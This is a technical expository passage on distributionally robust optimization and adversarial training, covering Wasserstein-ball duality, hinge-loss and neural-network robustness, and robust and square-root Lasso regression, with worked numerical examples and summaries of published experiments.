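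Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, proved that the worst loss over the Wasserstein ball is always at least as large as the worst loss when whole points share a total distance of nε. The two are equal, so splitting points offers no advantage, if for every w some training point lies where the loss is steepest. For the hinge loss, this means a point with a margin below 1, as in the support vector machine proof.

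The logistic loss never quite reaches its steepest slope of 1, so it does not meet this condition on any data. The worst-case expected loss over the Wasserstein ball is still the average loss plus ε‖w‖*, because a small part of a point's probability mass can move to where the slope is almost 1. The Wasserstein problem is also easier to solve because it is an ordinary convex program, whereas Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues knew of no efficient method for separable data when each point must move as a whole.

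### When the reduction fails

The reduction depends on the adversary being able to move a little mass very far. If the inputs in the example must stay between −3 and 3, the longest harmful move, from 2 to −3 or from −2 to 3, covers 5 units and causes a hinge loss of 4. Each unit of distance therefore adds at most 0.8 to the loss, and the worst average loss is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, below the 0.25 given by the norm penalty. In general, restricting the inputs makes the penalty an upper bound on the worst loss, and the exact problem becomes a larger convex program. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues computed worst cases for ten MNIST digits with each pixel limited to its actual range of 0 to 1. In the worst distributions they found, every image moved as a whole instead of splitting.

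The order p also matters. At p = 2, the adversary can move a fraction γ of the data by at most ε/√γ, which raises the average loss by at most √γ × ε‖w‖*. This bound goes to zero with γ, so moving a tiny fraction of the data very far no longer does much harm. At p = 1, the same attack can make a loss with unbounded slope, such as the squared loss, grow without limit.

Finally, the reduction assumes that every label is correct. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also let the adversary flip a label at a cost κ, counted in the same units as distance. The robust problem is then

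minimize λε + (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ
subject to sᵢ ≥ hinge loss of point i, sᵢ ≥ (hinge loss with the label flipped) − κλ, λ ≥ ‖w‖*.

As κ goes to infinity, the constraint for flipped labels disappears and the problem reduces to the ordinary regularized machine. When κ is finite, a point classified correctly by a very large margin can be penalized heavily, because its loss would be high if its label were wrong.

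### Experiments with uncertain labels

An infinite κ gives the ordinary regularized machine, so the experiments in *Regularization via Mass Transportation* mainly test whether allowing for wrong labels helps. The first experiment used three pairs of similar MNIST digits, with 500 training images and 100 random trials for each pair. Of the five values of κ tried with linear classifiers, 0.25 gave the highest accuracy for all three pairs, and accuracy depended less on the choice of ε than with an infinite κ. These comparisons used the test images to find the best values.

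In a fairer comparison, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues chose all parameters by cross-validation on the training data. The table gives the average percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Digits | Kernel | Regularized machine | With label flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | Polynomial | 98.9 | 99.1 |
| 3 and 8 | Polynomial | 95.2 | 97.0 |
| 4 and 9 | Polynomial | 95.0 | 96.5 |
| 1 and 7 | Gaussian | 99.1 | 99.2 |
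| 3 and 8 | Gaussian | 97.0 | 97.2 |
| 4 and 9 | Gaussian | 96.8 | 96.9 |

Label flips helped noticeably with the polynomial kernel on the two harder pairs. With the Gaussian kernel, which was already more accurate, they added at most 0.2 points.

They then trained linear classifiers on ten small data sets from a public repository, using three norms to measure distance. The score was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The version with label flips scored higher than the regularized machine in 24 of the 30 comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in five, four of them on the climate and ionosphere data. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, however, describe the improvement as consistent across all data sets. The largest gain was 3.1 percentage points, on data about thoracic surgery, where the scores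 varied by more than 6 points between trials.

The same results include the ordinary norm penalty, which protects against moved inputs but not label flips. On the ionosphere data, the Euclidean penalty raised the score from 85.0 to 90.4, and allowing label flips lowered it to 89.9. On the Australian credit data, the penalty raised the score from 91.6 to 92.0, and allowing label flips raised it to 92.3. The radius was chosen by cross-validation in all these cases. It can also be chosen from theory, by making the ball large enough to contain the true distribution, but the required radius shrinks very slowly with n when the inputs have many dimensions.

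## Staib and Jegelka: adversarial training as a special case

The duality formula for Wasserstein balls covers every finite p. At p = ∞, the only limit is on how far any mass may travel, so the adversary does not have to divide a total amount of movement among the data points. Staib and Jegelka proved that this adversary causes exactly the same loss as the pointwise adversary in adversarial training.

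### Robust optimization for neural networks

Two groups wrote down the robust training problem for neural networks in the same month, November 2015. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, started from robust linear programs, cited the support vector machine result of Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, and proposed

min over θ of Σᵢ max over x̃ᵢ in Uᵢ of ℓ(x̃ᵢ, yᵢ; θ),

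where Uᵢ is an uncertainty set around the training input xᵢ. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, proposed the same problem with norm balls as the sets. Goodfellow and colleagues had already discussed a min-max problem of this kind, but mainly as a form of regularization for logistic regression.

Neither group could compute the inner maximum exactly. Shaham and colleagues took one gradient step per batch, with the direction set by the norm. Under an ℓ∞ limit, every pixel changes by the same amount, while under an ℓ1 limit, only the pixel with the steepest slope changes. Changing that one pixel made the network misclassify some digits. Shaham and colleagues collected 1,203 altered MNIST digits that an ordinary network misclassified. After robust training, the network classified 80.0% of them correctly with ℓ∞ sets, 76.6% with ℓ2 sets and 33.8% with ℓ1 sets.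 Accuracy on clean digits rose slightly, from 99.09% to 99.33% with ℓ∞ sets.

The digits had been altered to fool the old network. New attacks on the retrained networks also succeeded less often, but these attacks used a single gradient step. Mądry and colleagues objected that such tests are unreliable. Shaham and colleagues had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. An adversary who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every digit into the same grey square, so the 70% accuracy only showed that the attack was weak.

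Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a multi-step attack and found that robust training needs larger networks. Small networks trained this way gave every input the same label, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate. A straight line may separate two groups of points, but a boundary that also separates the squares around those points may have to bend. Mądry and colleagues also traced the min-max problem to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions, which began in 1939, earlier than the origin usually given for robust optimization.

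Their objective is an average over the true data distribution, but a learner can minimize only the average over the training points. Shaham and colleagues assumed that many test inputs lie close to training inputs of the same class, so that protecting a small region around each training input would also protect those test inputs. Neither paper proved that robustness on the training set carries over to attacks on new inputs. Staib and Jegelka hoped to close this gap with a Wasserstein ball large enough to contain the true distribution.

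### The pointwise adversary and the Wasserstein ball

Their Proposition 3.1 compares two adversaries that face the same model. For fixed parameters θ and any p from 1 to ∞,

average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ)] ≤ worst expected loss over the Wₚ ball of radius ε,

with equality at p = ∞. The average on the left runs over the data, and the ball is centred on the same data.

1. For each data point, let T(x, y) be the input within ε of x that has the highest loss. Moving every input to T(x, y) and keeping its label gives a new distribution. Its average loss is the left-hand side.
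2. This move is a transport plan in which nothing travels further than ε. The average of distanceᵖ is therefore at most εᵖ, and the new distribution lies in the Wₚ ball for every p. The distributional adversary can choose it, which proves the inequality.
3. Now let p = ∞, and take any distribution in the ball. Some plan produces it from the data without moving any mass further than ε. The plan may split the mass at x among several places, but they all lie within ε of x, so none has a higher loss than T(x, y). The average loss is therefore at most the left-hand side, and the two sides are equal.

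For finite p the third step fails, because some of the mass may travel further than ε if the rest travels less.

The argument also requires the labels to stay fixed. Staib and Jegelka say that their adversary never changes labels, but the transport cost in their proof counts only the distance between inputs. If that cost were the only constraint, the adversary could make every correct prediction wrong by flipping labels, without moving any input. *Adversarial flows* (2024) fixes this by using a transport distance that is finite only if no mass changes its label, and proves the equivalence for that distance.

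The proof does not work for φ-divergence balls that reweight the data, because the distributions in these balls contain no perturbed inputs. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) likewise finds close links between adversarial training and Wasserstein balls, but apparently no strong links with φ-divergences.

Sources differ on who discovered the equality at p = ∞. Kuhn and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Gao and others, who proved it for discrete distributions. Papers on adversarial training such as *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) and *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) cite Staib and Jegelka.

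The equality concerns exact maxima. The loss that projected gradient descent finds is only a lower bound on both sides.

### Continuous distributions

With n training points, the proof involves only n worst inputs, which we can pick one at a time. If no input reaches the highest loss, one that comes close will do. For a continuous distribution, we have to choose T at infinitely many points, and the resulting function might be too irregular for its average to be defined.

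Kuhn and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the possible data form a closed and bounded set and that the loss is upper semicontinuous. Upper semicontinuity means that the loss at a point is never below the limit of the losses at points approaching it. Together, these assumptions ensure that each ball contains an input with the highest loss and that T can be chosen to be measurable, or regular enough to have an average.

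Their proof of the upper bound shows what happens to the price λ at p = ∞. Let c be a transport cost that is zero for moves of up to ε and positive for longer ones, and give the adversary a budget of zero. For n training points, the worst expected loss is then at most

min over λ ≥ 0 of (1/n) Σᵢ max over z of [ℓ(z) − λ c(z, zᵢ)].

Raising λ adds no penalty for the learner, because λ multiplies a budget of zero. As λ grows without limit, the penalty on moves longer than ε outweighs any gain in loss, so only moves within ε remain. The limit is the worst loss within ε of each point, and λ no longer has to be chosen.

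Zhang and colleagues proved the equality for any measurable loss whose average on the original data is not minus infinity, provided that the space is complete and separable (as Euclidean space is) and the transport cost is continuous. The set of data need not be bounded, and the loss need not be semicontinuous. Their counterexample shows that the equality can fail if the transport cost is discontinuous. The data lie evenly along the left edge of a unit square, and the loss is 1 on the right edge and 0 elsewhere. The transport cost of crossing the square is 102 at constant height, and 101 plus the change in height otherwise.

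With a limit of 101, no point can cross, so the pointwise worst loss is 0. But an adversary who moves all the points across while swapping neighbouring heights can bring the largest cost as close to 101 as desired. The distance between distributions is the greatest lower bound of these costs, which is 101, so the even distribution on the right edge belongs to the ball, and its loss is 1. This difference between the two losses cannot arise in ordinary adversarial training, where the distance comes from a norm and is therefore continuous.

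In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) examined whether the pointwise worst loss is well defined, and they complain that neglecting this question had led to incorrect proofs. Suppose a classifier errs on a set A. The adversary succeeds from every point within ε of A, so the probability of an error under attack is the probability of this enlarged set. Probability theory normally works with Borel sets, which come from open sets through countably many unions, intersections and complements. Pydi and Jog show that enlarging a Borel set by ε can produce a set that is not Borel and so may have no probability in the usual sense.

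Earlier work had avoided the problem by enlarging A to include all points at distance at most ε from A, which always gives a closed set. That definition can overstate what the adversary can do. If A is the open interval from 0 to 1, the point −ε is at distance ε from A, but every point in A is more than ε away from it. The two definitions agree in Euclidean space when the data have a probability density.

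Pydi and Jog instead assign probabilities to a larger class of sets. The pointwise worst loss then equals the worst loss over the ∞-Wasserstein ball whenever the loss is upper semi-analytic, which every Borel measurable function is. In Euclidean space, Lebesgue measurability is enough. If the loss is also upper semicontinuous, a single map T attains the worst case, so an adversary gains nothing from moving points at random or splitting them. The cross-entropy loss of an ordinary network is continuous in the input, so it meets all these conditions.

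### Two uses of the equality

The ∞-Wasserstein ball helps to calculate the lowest error that any classifier can achieve under attack. For two equally common labels, earlier papers had shown that this error is

½ × (1 − D),

where D is the smallest fraction of the mass that must travel further than 2ε when one class is moved onto the other. Take the example with inputs of 0.05 for one label and −0.05 for the other. At ε = 0.1, no mass has to travel further than 0.2, so D = 0 and the lowest error is 50%. At ε = 0.04, all of it has to travel further than 0.08, so D = 1 and a perfect classifier exists. Pydi and Jog extended the formula to labels of unequal frequency. They also proved, for Euclidean space, that the adversary has one best pair of distributions in the ∞-Wasserstein balls around the two classes, and that the lowest error under attack is the lowest ordinary error for this pair. At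 ε = 0.1, the adversary can move both inputs to 0, where no classifier can tell them apart.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* applies the equality to training data that an attacker has already altered. Suppose the attacker moved each input by at most ε. Wasserstein distance is symmetric, so the clean data lie within ε of the altered data. The adversarial training loss on the altered data is the worst loss over a ball that contains the clean data, so it is an upper bound for the ordinary loss on the clean data.

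### Sharing a budget among examples

For finite p, Lemma 3.1 of Staib and Jegelka replaces the distributional adversary's choice of a distribution with a list of perturbations, one per training point:

maximize (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ)
subject to (1/n) Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ᵖ ≤ εᵖ.

If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance and no point can move farther than D, then the maximum of this problem is at most LD/n below the worst expected loss over the ball.

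The lemma simplifies a result from Gao and Kleywegt's *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016), which proved that if a worst-case distribution exists, then one exists that moves n − 1 of the points whole and splits the remaining point between at most two destinations. The duality formula suggests why. At the optimal λ, each point goes wherever its loss minus λ times the transport cost is highest. Some points may have two equally good destinations, one near and one far. The adversary can send these points to the far destination one at a time until the budget runs out, and only the last one may need splitting to use the budget exactly. Returning that point to its original position frees some of the budget and lowers the average loss by at most LD/n.

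The separable example, with inputs 2 and −2 that must stay between −3 and 3, shows the effect of n. Under W₁ with ε = 0.25, splitting a point caused an average loss of 0.2, while moving whole points caused none. With ten copies of each input, the total budget is 20 × 0.25 = 5, enough to move one whole point 5 units. That point's hinge loss becomes 4, so the average loss is 4/20 = 0.2, the same as with splitting.

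The three training points with margins 2, 0.5 and −0.5 show how the adversary's strength depends on p. As before, ‖w‖* = 1 and the average hinge loss without an attack is 0.667. With ε = 0.2, the adversary leaves the point with margin 2 alone and divides the budget equally between the other two. At p = 2, it can move each of them by t, where (t² + t²)/3 = 0.04, so t = √0.06 ≈ 0.245.

| p | Distance moved by each of the two points | Average loss |
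|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 7 | 0.212 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 0.221 | 0.814 |
| 3 | 0.229 | 0.819 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.830 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.867 |

At p = 1 an unequal division would do just as well. None of these values requires splitting a point.

The adversary at p = ∞ wastes the allowance of the point with margin 2, while adversaries with finite p can transfer some or all of it to other points. If all three margins were below 1, the average loss would rise by 0.2 for every p. A finite p helps the adversary only when some examples are more vulnerable than others.

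Staib and Jegelka describe an adversary with a shared budget as stronger, while Xu and colleagues had called shared budgets less conservative than a box. As in the support vector machine example, the comparison depends on the total budget that the points share. Xu and colleagues set this total at ε, whereas a W₁ ball of radius ε allows nε. Xu and colleagues' budget corresponds to a Wasserstein radius of ε/n, which for 1,000 training points is a thousandth of the radius that Staib and Jegelka use.

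### An algorithm with stored budgets

In a neural network, the loss rises at a different rate at each input. Write gᵢ for the gradient of the loss at input i. By the dual-norm identity, a perturbation of length εᵢ raises the linearized loss by up to εᵢ‖gᵢ‖*. For p between 1 and ∞, the best way to share the budget is to make

εᵢ proportional to ‖gᵢ‖* raised to the power 1/(p − 1).

Suppose two examples have gradient norms of 1 and 4 and a common radius of 0.1. At p = 2 the exponent is 1, so the second example's budget is four times the first's, and the budgets are 0.034 and 0.137. At p = 7 the exponent is 1/6 and the budgets are 0.085 and 0.108. As p grows, the exponent goes to zero and both budgets approach 0.1, the radius the pointwise adversary uses for every example. At p = 2 the linearized loss rises by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.25 for the pointwise adversary.

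Computing all the gradients at once would be too slow for a large training set, so Algorithm 1 of Staib and Jegelka works in batches:

1. Store a budget εᵢ = ε for every training example.
2. Draw a batch and add up εᵢᵖ over its members.
3. Perturb the batch's inputs to raise their loss, keeping the sum of ‖δᵢ‖ᵖ within that total.
4. Store the new lengths ‖δᵢ‖ as the budgets of these examples.
5. Take an ordinary training step on the perturbed batch, and return to step 2.

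Each batch redistributes only the budget its examples already had, so the sum over the whole training set never exceeds nεᵖ. If the examples with gradient norms 1 and 4 form a batch at p = 2, the example with norm 4 ends with a budget of 0.137, which it keeps for its next batch. The computer stores one number per example instead of a perturbed 784-pixel image.

The fast version of step 3 linearizes the loss once and uses the formula above. With an ℓ∞ limit on pixels, it moves every pixel of example i by εᵢ in the direction of the gradient's sign. This is the fast gradient sign method with a separate radius for each example, and it takes about as long as the standard method.

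A slower version uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which repeats the linearization several times. Each time, it finds the best list of perturbations for the current linear approximation and moves part of the way towards that list. The set of allowed lists is convex, so the result is also allowed. Projected gradient descent would instead have to project a whole batch onto the shared limit, which Staib and Jegelka found hard to implement on graphics processors.

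*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, appeared at about the same time and replaced the limit on distance with a penalty. Staib and Jegelka kept the limit because no formula gives the penalty corresponding to a given ε. They report that for fixed network parameters their algorithm improves the adversary's objective at each iteration, but do not prove that it converges.

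### Tests on MNIST

Staib and Jegelka trained small convolutional networks on MNIST with an ℓ∞ radius of ε = 0.1 and attacked them with 15 steps of the iterated fast gradient sign method at radii from 0 to 0.2. They first ran the fast version of their algorithm with p set to 2, 3, 4 and 7. Consistent with the theory, as p grew, the stored budgets clustered more closely around 0.1 and the test error approached that of a network trained with the ordinary fast gradient sign method.

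In their main comparison, Staib and Jegelka tested six training methods with p = 2. The network trained without an adversary did worst. The fast distributional method was about as good as the penalty method, which takes 15 steps, and the Frank–Wolfe version was better than both. But ordinary adversarial training was competitive with the Frank–Wolfe version when it used the one-step attack, and did best when it used the 15-step attack.

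An attack with an ℓ2 limit gave the same pattern. The penalty method still did worse, even though it might have benefited from being the only one trained for that norm, and Staib and Jegelka had picked the best of nine settings for it.

They suggest two reasons why the stronger adversary did not produce the more robust network. One is that their algorithms may not have solved the distributional problem well. Some of their results support this. The fast version trained less stably with smaller batches, and with small ones the network did poorly even on clean digits. They think a larger batch helps because it updates more of the budgets at once. The Frank–Wolfe version used batches of only 128 in the main comparison. That size caused problems for the fast version, but they did not test whether it caused the same problems for Frank–Wolfe.

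The other reason is that distributional training may select a network with a higher loss against the pointwise adversary because its loss against the distributional one is lower. Suppose network A has a worst loss of 0.30 against the pointwise adversary and 0.50 against the distributional adversary, while network B has 0.35 and 0.45. Both pairs satisfy Proposition 3.1. Distributional training selects B, although A has the lower loss under a pointwise attack.

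Ordinary adversarial training minimizes the pointwise worst loss on the training set, so if both methods solved their problems exactly, distributional training could at best match it there and could do better only on new data. The MNIST tests use new data, but every attack in them is pointwise. Measuring the distributional worst loss on the training set would help separate the two explanations. If the distributionally trained network had the higher loss by this measure too, its training could not have reached the optimum.

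## Linear regression, where the link is exact

For the hinge loss, a shared budget became a norm penalty only if the data were non-separable or the adversary could split training points. Linear regression with the squared loss needs neither condition. It predicts a number yᵢ by w·xᵢ, so the residual of point i is rᵢ = yᵢ − w·xᵢ. Ordinary least squares chooses the w that minimizes the mean squared residual.

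### Robust least squares

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n inputs, and let r = y − Xw be the vector of residuals. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, treated the data as unknown but bounded and minimized the largest possible length of r. Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues (1997) solved a similar problem in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*.

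Suppose that the adversary adds a matrix Δ to X, and that the squares of its entries sum to at most ρ². Then

max over Δ of ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖₂ = ‖r‖₂ + ρ‖w‖₂.

The perturbation changes the residual vector by −Δw, which has length at most ρ‖w‖₂, so the left-hand side cannot exceed the right. The adversary reaches this bound by moving each input parallel to w by a distance proportional to its residual. The change in the residual vector then points in the same direction as r, so the two lengths add. If the same budget also covers errors in y, the penalty becomes ρ√(‖w‖₂² + 1).

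El Ghaoui and Lebret interpreted the method as a form of Tikhonov regularization (ridge regression in statistics), the classical remedy for unstable least squares. Their version computes the regularization parameter from the bound on the data errors.

### Errors in the features and the Lasso

The Lasso is least squares with a penalty λ‖w‖₁. Statisticians value it because it sets many weights to exactly zero. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, obtained its penalty by limiting the errors in each column of X instead of their overall size. Column j holds the values of feature j for all n points, and the adversary may change it by any vector of length at most cⱼ. The largest residual length is then

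‖r‖₂ + Σⱼ cⱼ|wⱼ|.

The proof is almost the same. The change in column j moves the residual vector by at most cⱼ|wⱼ|, and the adversary can make all these moves point along r.

With equal limits c = ε√n, dividing by √n gives the square-root Lasso, which minimizes

√(mean squared residual) + ε‖w‖₁.

*Square-Root Lasso* (Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang, 2010) introduced it under this name for a statistical reason explained below. It has the same solutions as the ordinary Lasso with a different penalty coefficient. Comparing the slopes of the two objectives gives λ = 2ε × (root mean squared residual at the solution), if the residuals are not all zero.

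In the robust problem, wⱼ = 0 if the adversary can make column j orthogonal to the residual vector with an error smaller than cⱼ. Bertsimas and colleagues describe this sparsity as a consequence of robustness, but it depends on the uncertainty set. El Ghaoui and Lebret's set leads to the penalty ρ‖w‖₂, which, as Xu and colleagues point out, does not produce sparse solutions. Xu and colleagues also proved that an algorithm that encourages sparsity cannot be stable, so protection against errors in the features does not guarantee every other kind of robustness.

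### The same radius for every input

Adversarial training instead limits each row of X. An input may move by at most ε, which changes its prediction by at most ε‖w‖*. The adversary chooses the direction that increases the absolute residual, so the worst mean squared error is

(1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + ε‖w‖*)².

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, based their analysis on this formula. Expanding the square gives

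mean squared residual + 2ε‖w‖* × (mean absolute residual) + ε²‖w‖*².

The middle term multiplies the norm by the size of the residuals, so the objective does not separate into a loss and a penalty on w. The solutions can still be very close to those of penalized regression. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables, Ribeiro and colleagues found that ℓ∞ adversarial training and the Lasso gave almost identical weights as they varied the regularization strength.

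### A separate budget for every input

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, placed both methods in one family. Their adversary chooses a distribution in a Wasserstein ball of order p and radius ε around the training data and cannot change the outputs yᵢ. Theorem 1 states that for every p from 2 to ∞, the worst expected squared loss equals the value of

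maximize (1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖w‖*)²
subject to tᵢ ≥ 0, (1/n) Σᵢ tᵢᵖ ≤ εᵖ.

For p = ∞, the constraint is tᵢ ≤ ε for every i. This is adversarial regression in which each input has its own radius tᵢ.

For finite p, the Wasserstein adversary may also split training points, but this gains nothing here, for the following reason.

1. Moving mass by a distance t costs ν = tᵖ per unit of mass. As a function of this cost, the highest loss it can cause is r² + 2|r|‖w‖*ν^(1/p) + ‖w‖*²ν^(2/p).
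2. If p ≥ 2, neither exponent exceeds 1, so the function is concave.
3. Suppose the adversary splits a point among destinations with different costs. By concavity, the average loss is at most the loss from moving the whole point at the average cost.

Stefansson and colleagues proved the theorem by applying strong duality to both problems, which works because of the same concavity. The error here is zero, but Staib and Jegelka's approximate lemma does not cover this case because the slope of the squared loss is unbounded.

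At p = 2, the worst case has a closed form. The numbers |rᵢ| and tᵢ‖w‖* form two vectors, and the length of their sum is greatest when they are parallel. The worst mean squared error is therefore

(√(mean squared residual) + ε‖w‖*)².

If the adversary's limit is on the ℓ∞ norm, minimizing this gives the square-root Lasso. If the limit is on the ℓ2 norm, it gives El Ghaoui and Lebret's problem with ρ = ε√n. At p = ∞, every tᵢ equals ε, which gives adversarial training. (The corollary for this case omits the factor 1/n.) Other researchers had already proved these two cases, but earlier results for the orders in between gave only a lower bound or an approximation.

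If two points have residuals of 1 and 3, the mean squared error without an adversary is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. With ε‖w‖* = 0.5, the results under attack are as follows.

| p | Increase in the residual of 1 | Increase in the residual of 3 | Worst mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 7.25 |
| 6 | 0.447 | 0.534 | 7.29 |
| 3 | 0.362 | 0.587 | 7.36 |
| 2 | 0.224 | 0.671 | 7.49 |

At p = 2, the adversary moves each point in proportion to its residual, so the badly fitted point moves three times as far as the other. This raises the worst error to only about 3% above the 7.25 that the pointwise adversary achieves. If the two residuals were equal, the worst error would be the same for every p.

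Below p = 2, the worst loss is infinite unless w = 0. In the example with p = 1, the two residuals can increase by a total of 1. An adversary who moves whole points does best to add all of this to the residual of 3, which gives a mean squared error of (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5. But an adversary who moves only a fraction γ of the point with that residual can increase the fraction's residual by 1/γ, which gives a mean squared error of 8 + 1/(2γ). This is 58 at γ = 0.01 and grows without limit as γ goes to zero. The same happens for every p below 2, because the squared loss grows faster with distance than the transport cost does.

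### Choosing the radius without knowing the noise

Suppose the outputs follow yᵢ = w₀·xᵢ + eᵢ, where w₀ is the true weight vector and eᵢ is random noise with standard deviation σ. The penalty weight λ should be just large enough to stop the learner from fitting chance correlations between the noise and the features. For the ordinary Lasso, these correlations grow in proportion to σ, so λ must grow with σ too, and σ is hard to estimate when there are more features than data points. Belloni and colleagues removed this dependence by taking the square root of the squared error. The slope of the root mean squared residual at w₀ has the noise in both its numerator and its denominator, so σ cancels.

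Ribeiro and colleagues found the same property in ℓ∞ adversarial training, and Stefansson and colleagues proved it for every p from 2 to ∞. Their condition on the radius is

ε > 2‖Xᵀe‖ / (n^(1/p) ‖e‖_q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Doubling all the noise leaves the right-hand side unchanged. For normally distributed noise and d features with values between −M and M, a radius proportional to M√(log(d)/n) satisfies the condition with high probability once n is large enough. Choosing the radius still requires some knowledge of the shape of the noise distribution. For the square-root Lasso, Belloni and colleagues replaced the normality assumption with milder conditions on the moments.

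The resulting guarantee concerns the in-sample error, the mean squared difference between the fitted predictions w·xᵢ and the noiseless values w₀·xᵢ at the training inputs. It is at most

6ε‖w₀‖* × ‖e‖_q/n^(1/q) + 2ε²‖w₀‖*².

The factor ‖e‖_q/n^(1/q) stays close to a constant multiple of σ, so with the recommended radius the error falls at least as fast as n^(−1/2). Noisier data still give a larger error, even though the radius is the same.

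With an ℓ∞ limit on the inputs, the rate improves to 1/n for a fixed number of features under a restricted eigenvalue condition. This condition roughly means that any change in the weights concentrated on a few features must noticeably change the predictions. Two nearly identical features violate it, because shifting weight from one to the other barely changes the predictions. The bound grows with s², where s is the number of nonzero true weights. The proof uses ‖v‖₁ ≤ s‖v‖₂ for a vector v with s nonzero entries, and the sharper inequality ‖v‖₁ ≤ √s‖v‖₂ would reduce s² to s.

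When Ribeiro and colleagues predicted a trait of wheat from its genes, they set the radius by a similar rule, using simulated noise in place of the unknown real noise. The method did about as well as a Lasso with a penalty chosen by cross-validation. A radius chosen this way serves a different purpose from one that describes an attack. It shrinks as the data set grows, whereas an attacker who can move inputs by 0.1 can still do so after the learner collects more data.

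### Very small and very large radii

If ε is large enough, the best robust model ignores the inputs. Stefansson and colleagues proved that w = 0 is optimal exactly when

ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖ / (n^(1/p) ‖y‖_q).

When there are more features than data points and the rows of X are linearly independent, many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly. If ε is below a positive threshold, the robust solution is the one among them with the smallest ‖w‖*. Ridge regression and the Lasso approach such a fit only as their penalties go to zero. The threshold is the same for every p above 2 and usually higher for p = 2.

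A single data point with y = 1 and ‖x‖₂ = 1 shows why the change is abrupt. With an ℓ2 adversary, the best w is a multiple of the input, w = ax, and the worst absolute residual is |1 − a| + ε|a|. This is smallest at a = 1, a perfect fit, when ε < 1, and at a = 0 when ε > 1. With more data, there is usually an intermediate range of radii where the best w neither fits the data perfectly nor equals zero.

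A perfect fit also fits the noise, so robust training with a small radius does not prevent overfitting. Ribeiro and colleagues showed that for large n, the radius their error bound requires is above the threshold. In the wheat experiment with 1,000 features, adversarial training with the best radius clearly outperformed the smallest perfect fit, but the difference became small as they added features.

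### Simulations

Stefansson and colleagues tested the predictions for p = 2, 3, 6 and ∞, with an ℓ∞ limit and noise of standard deviation 0.5. For the fast rate, they drew ten independent features uniformly between −1 and 1, with five true weights equal to 3 and the rest zero. For the slow rate, they used two features with true weights 2 and −1 and a correlation of 1 − 3/√n, and varied n from 4,096 to 10,240. Averaged over ten runs, the in-sample error fell at a rate close to 1/n in the first test and close to n^(−1/2) in the second.

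In the second design, changing the weights from (2, −1) to (1, 0) reduces ‖w‖₁ from 3 to 1 but changes the predictions by a mean square of only 6/√n, or 0.094 at n = 4,096, so the penalty favours the wrong weights. Ordinary least squares has an expected in-sample error of σ² times the number of features, divided by n. This is 2.5/n in the first design and 0.5/n in the second, which is the fast rate in both. The experiments therefore confirm the predicted rates but don't show a benefit from robustness. The general bound is also loose: in the first design at n = 10,000, with a 4% chance of failure, it exceeds 8, while the expected error of least squares is 0.00025.

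They tested the extreme radii on 30 data points with 60 normally distributed features. At radii below the predicted thresholds, the training error dropped to the level of rounding error. These thresholds coincided for p = 3, 6 and ∞ and were higher for p = 2. The weights reached zero where the theory predicted.

The choice of p made little difference to the in-sample error, and the rates in the bounds do not depend on it, but it had more effect on running time. Stefansson and colleagues' faster algorithm alternates between finding the worst radii tᵢ and solving a weighted ridge regression. It takes considerably longer at p = 3 and 6, where the worst loss has no closed form, than at p = 2 and ∞. They leave open whether an intermediate p would give a significantly different error on some data.

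## Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi: a penalty in place of a fixed radius

The dual-norm identity solves the adversary's problem only for linear scores. A neural network's loss may have many local peaks within a ball, and gradient ascent can stop at a low one. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* therefore replaces the radius chosen in advance with a penalty on the distance the adversary moves the input. If the penalty is large enough, the adversary's problem has a single peak.

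### Why the inner maximum is hard

Many networks apply the function max(0, t), called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, after each layer. Sinha and colleagues proved that finding the worst perturbation of such a network's input within a box is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They relied on work by Katz and others, who had linked the problem to 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a logical formula.

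A small network shows the connection. Give each variable of the formula an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. For the clause "A or not B or C", compute

1 − max(0, 1 − (x_A + (1 − x_B) + x_C)),

which equals 1 if the three terms in the inner bracket add up to at least 1, and is smaller otherwise. Add up these values for all clauses, then subtract xⱼ − max(0, 2xⱼ − 1) for every variable. The subtracted amount is zero when xⱼ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The output therefore reaches the number of clauses only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Anyone who could maximize this network over the box could also tell whether the formula has a solution.

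The result concerns the hardest networks, and a trained network may be easier. But the result makes a general formula as short as ε‖w‖* very unlikely.

### A price for distance

At p = 2, the duality formula for Wasserstein balls gives the worst expected loss as

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε² + (1/n) Σᵢ max over δ of [ℓ(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ; θ) − λ‖δ‖₂²] }.

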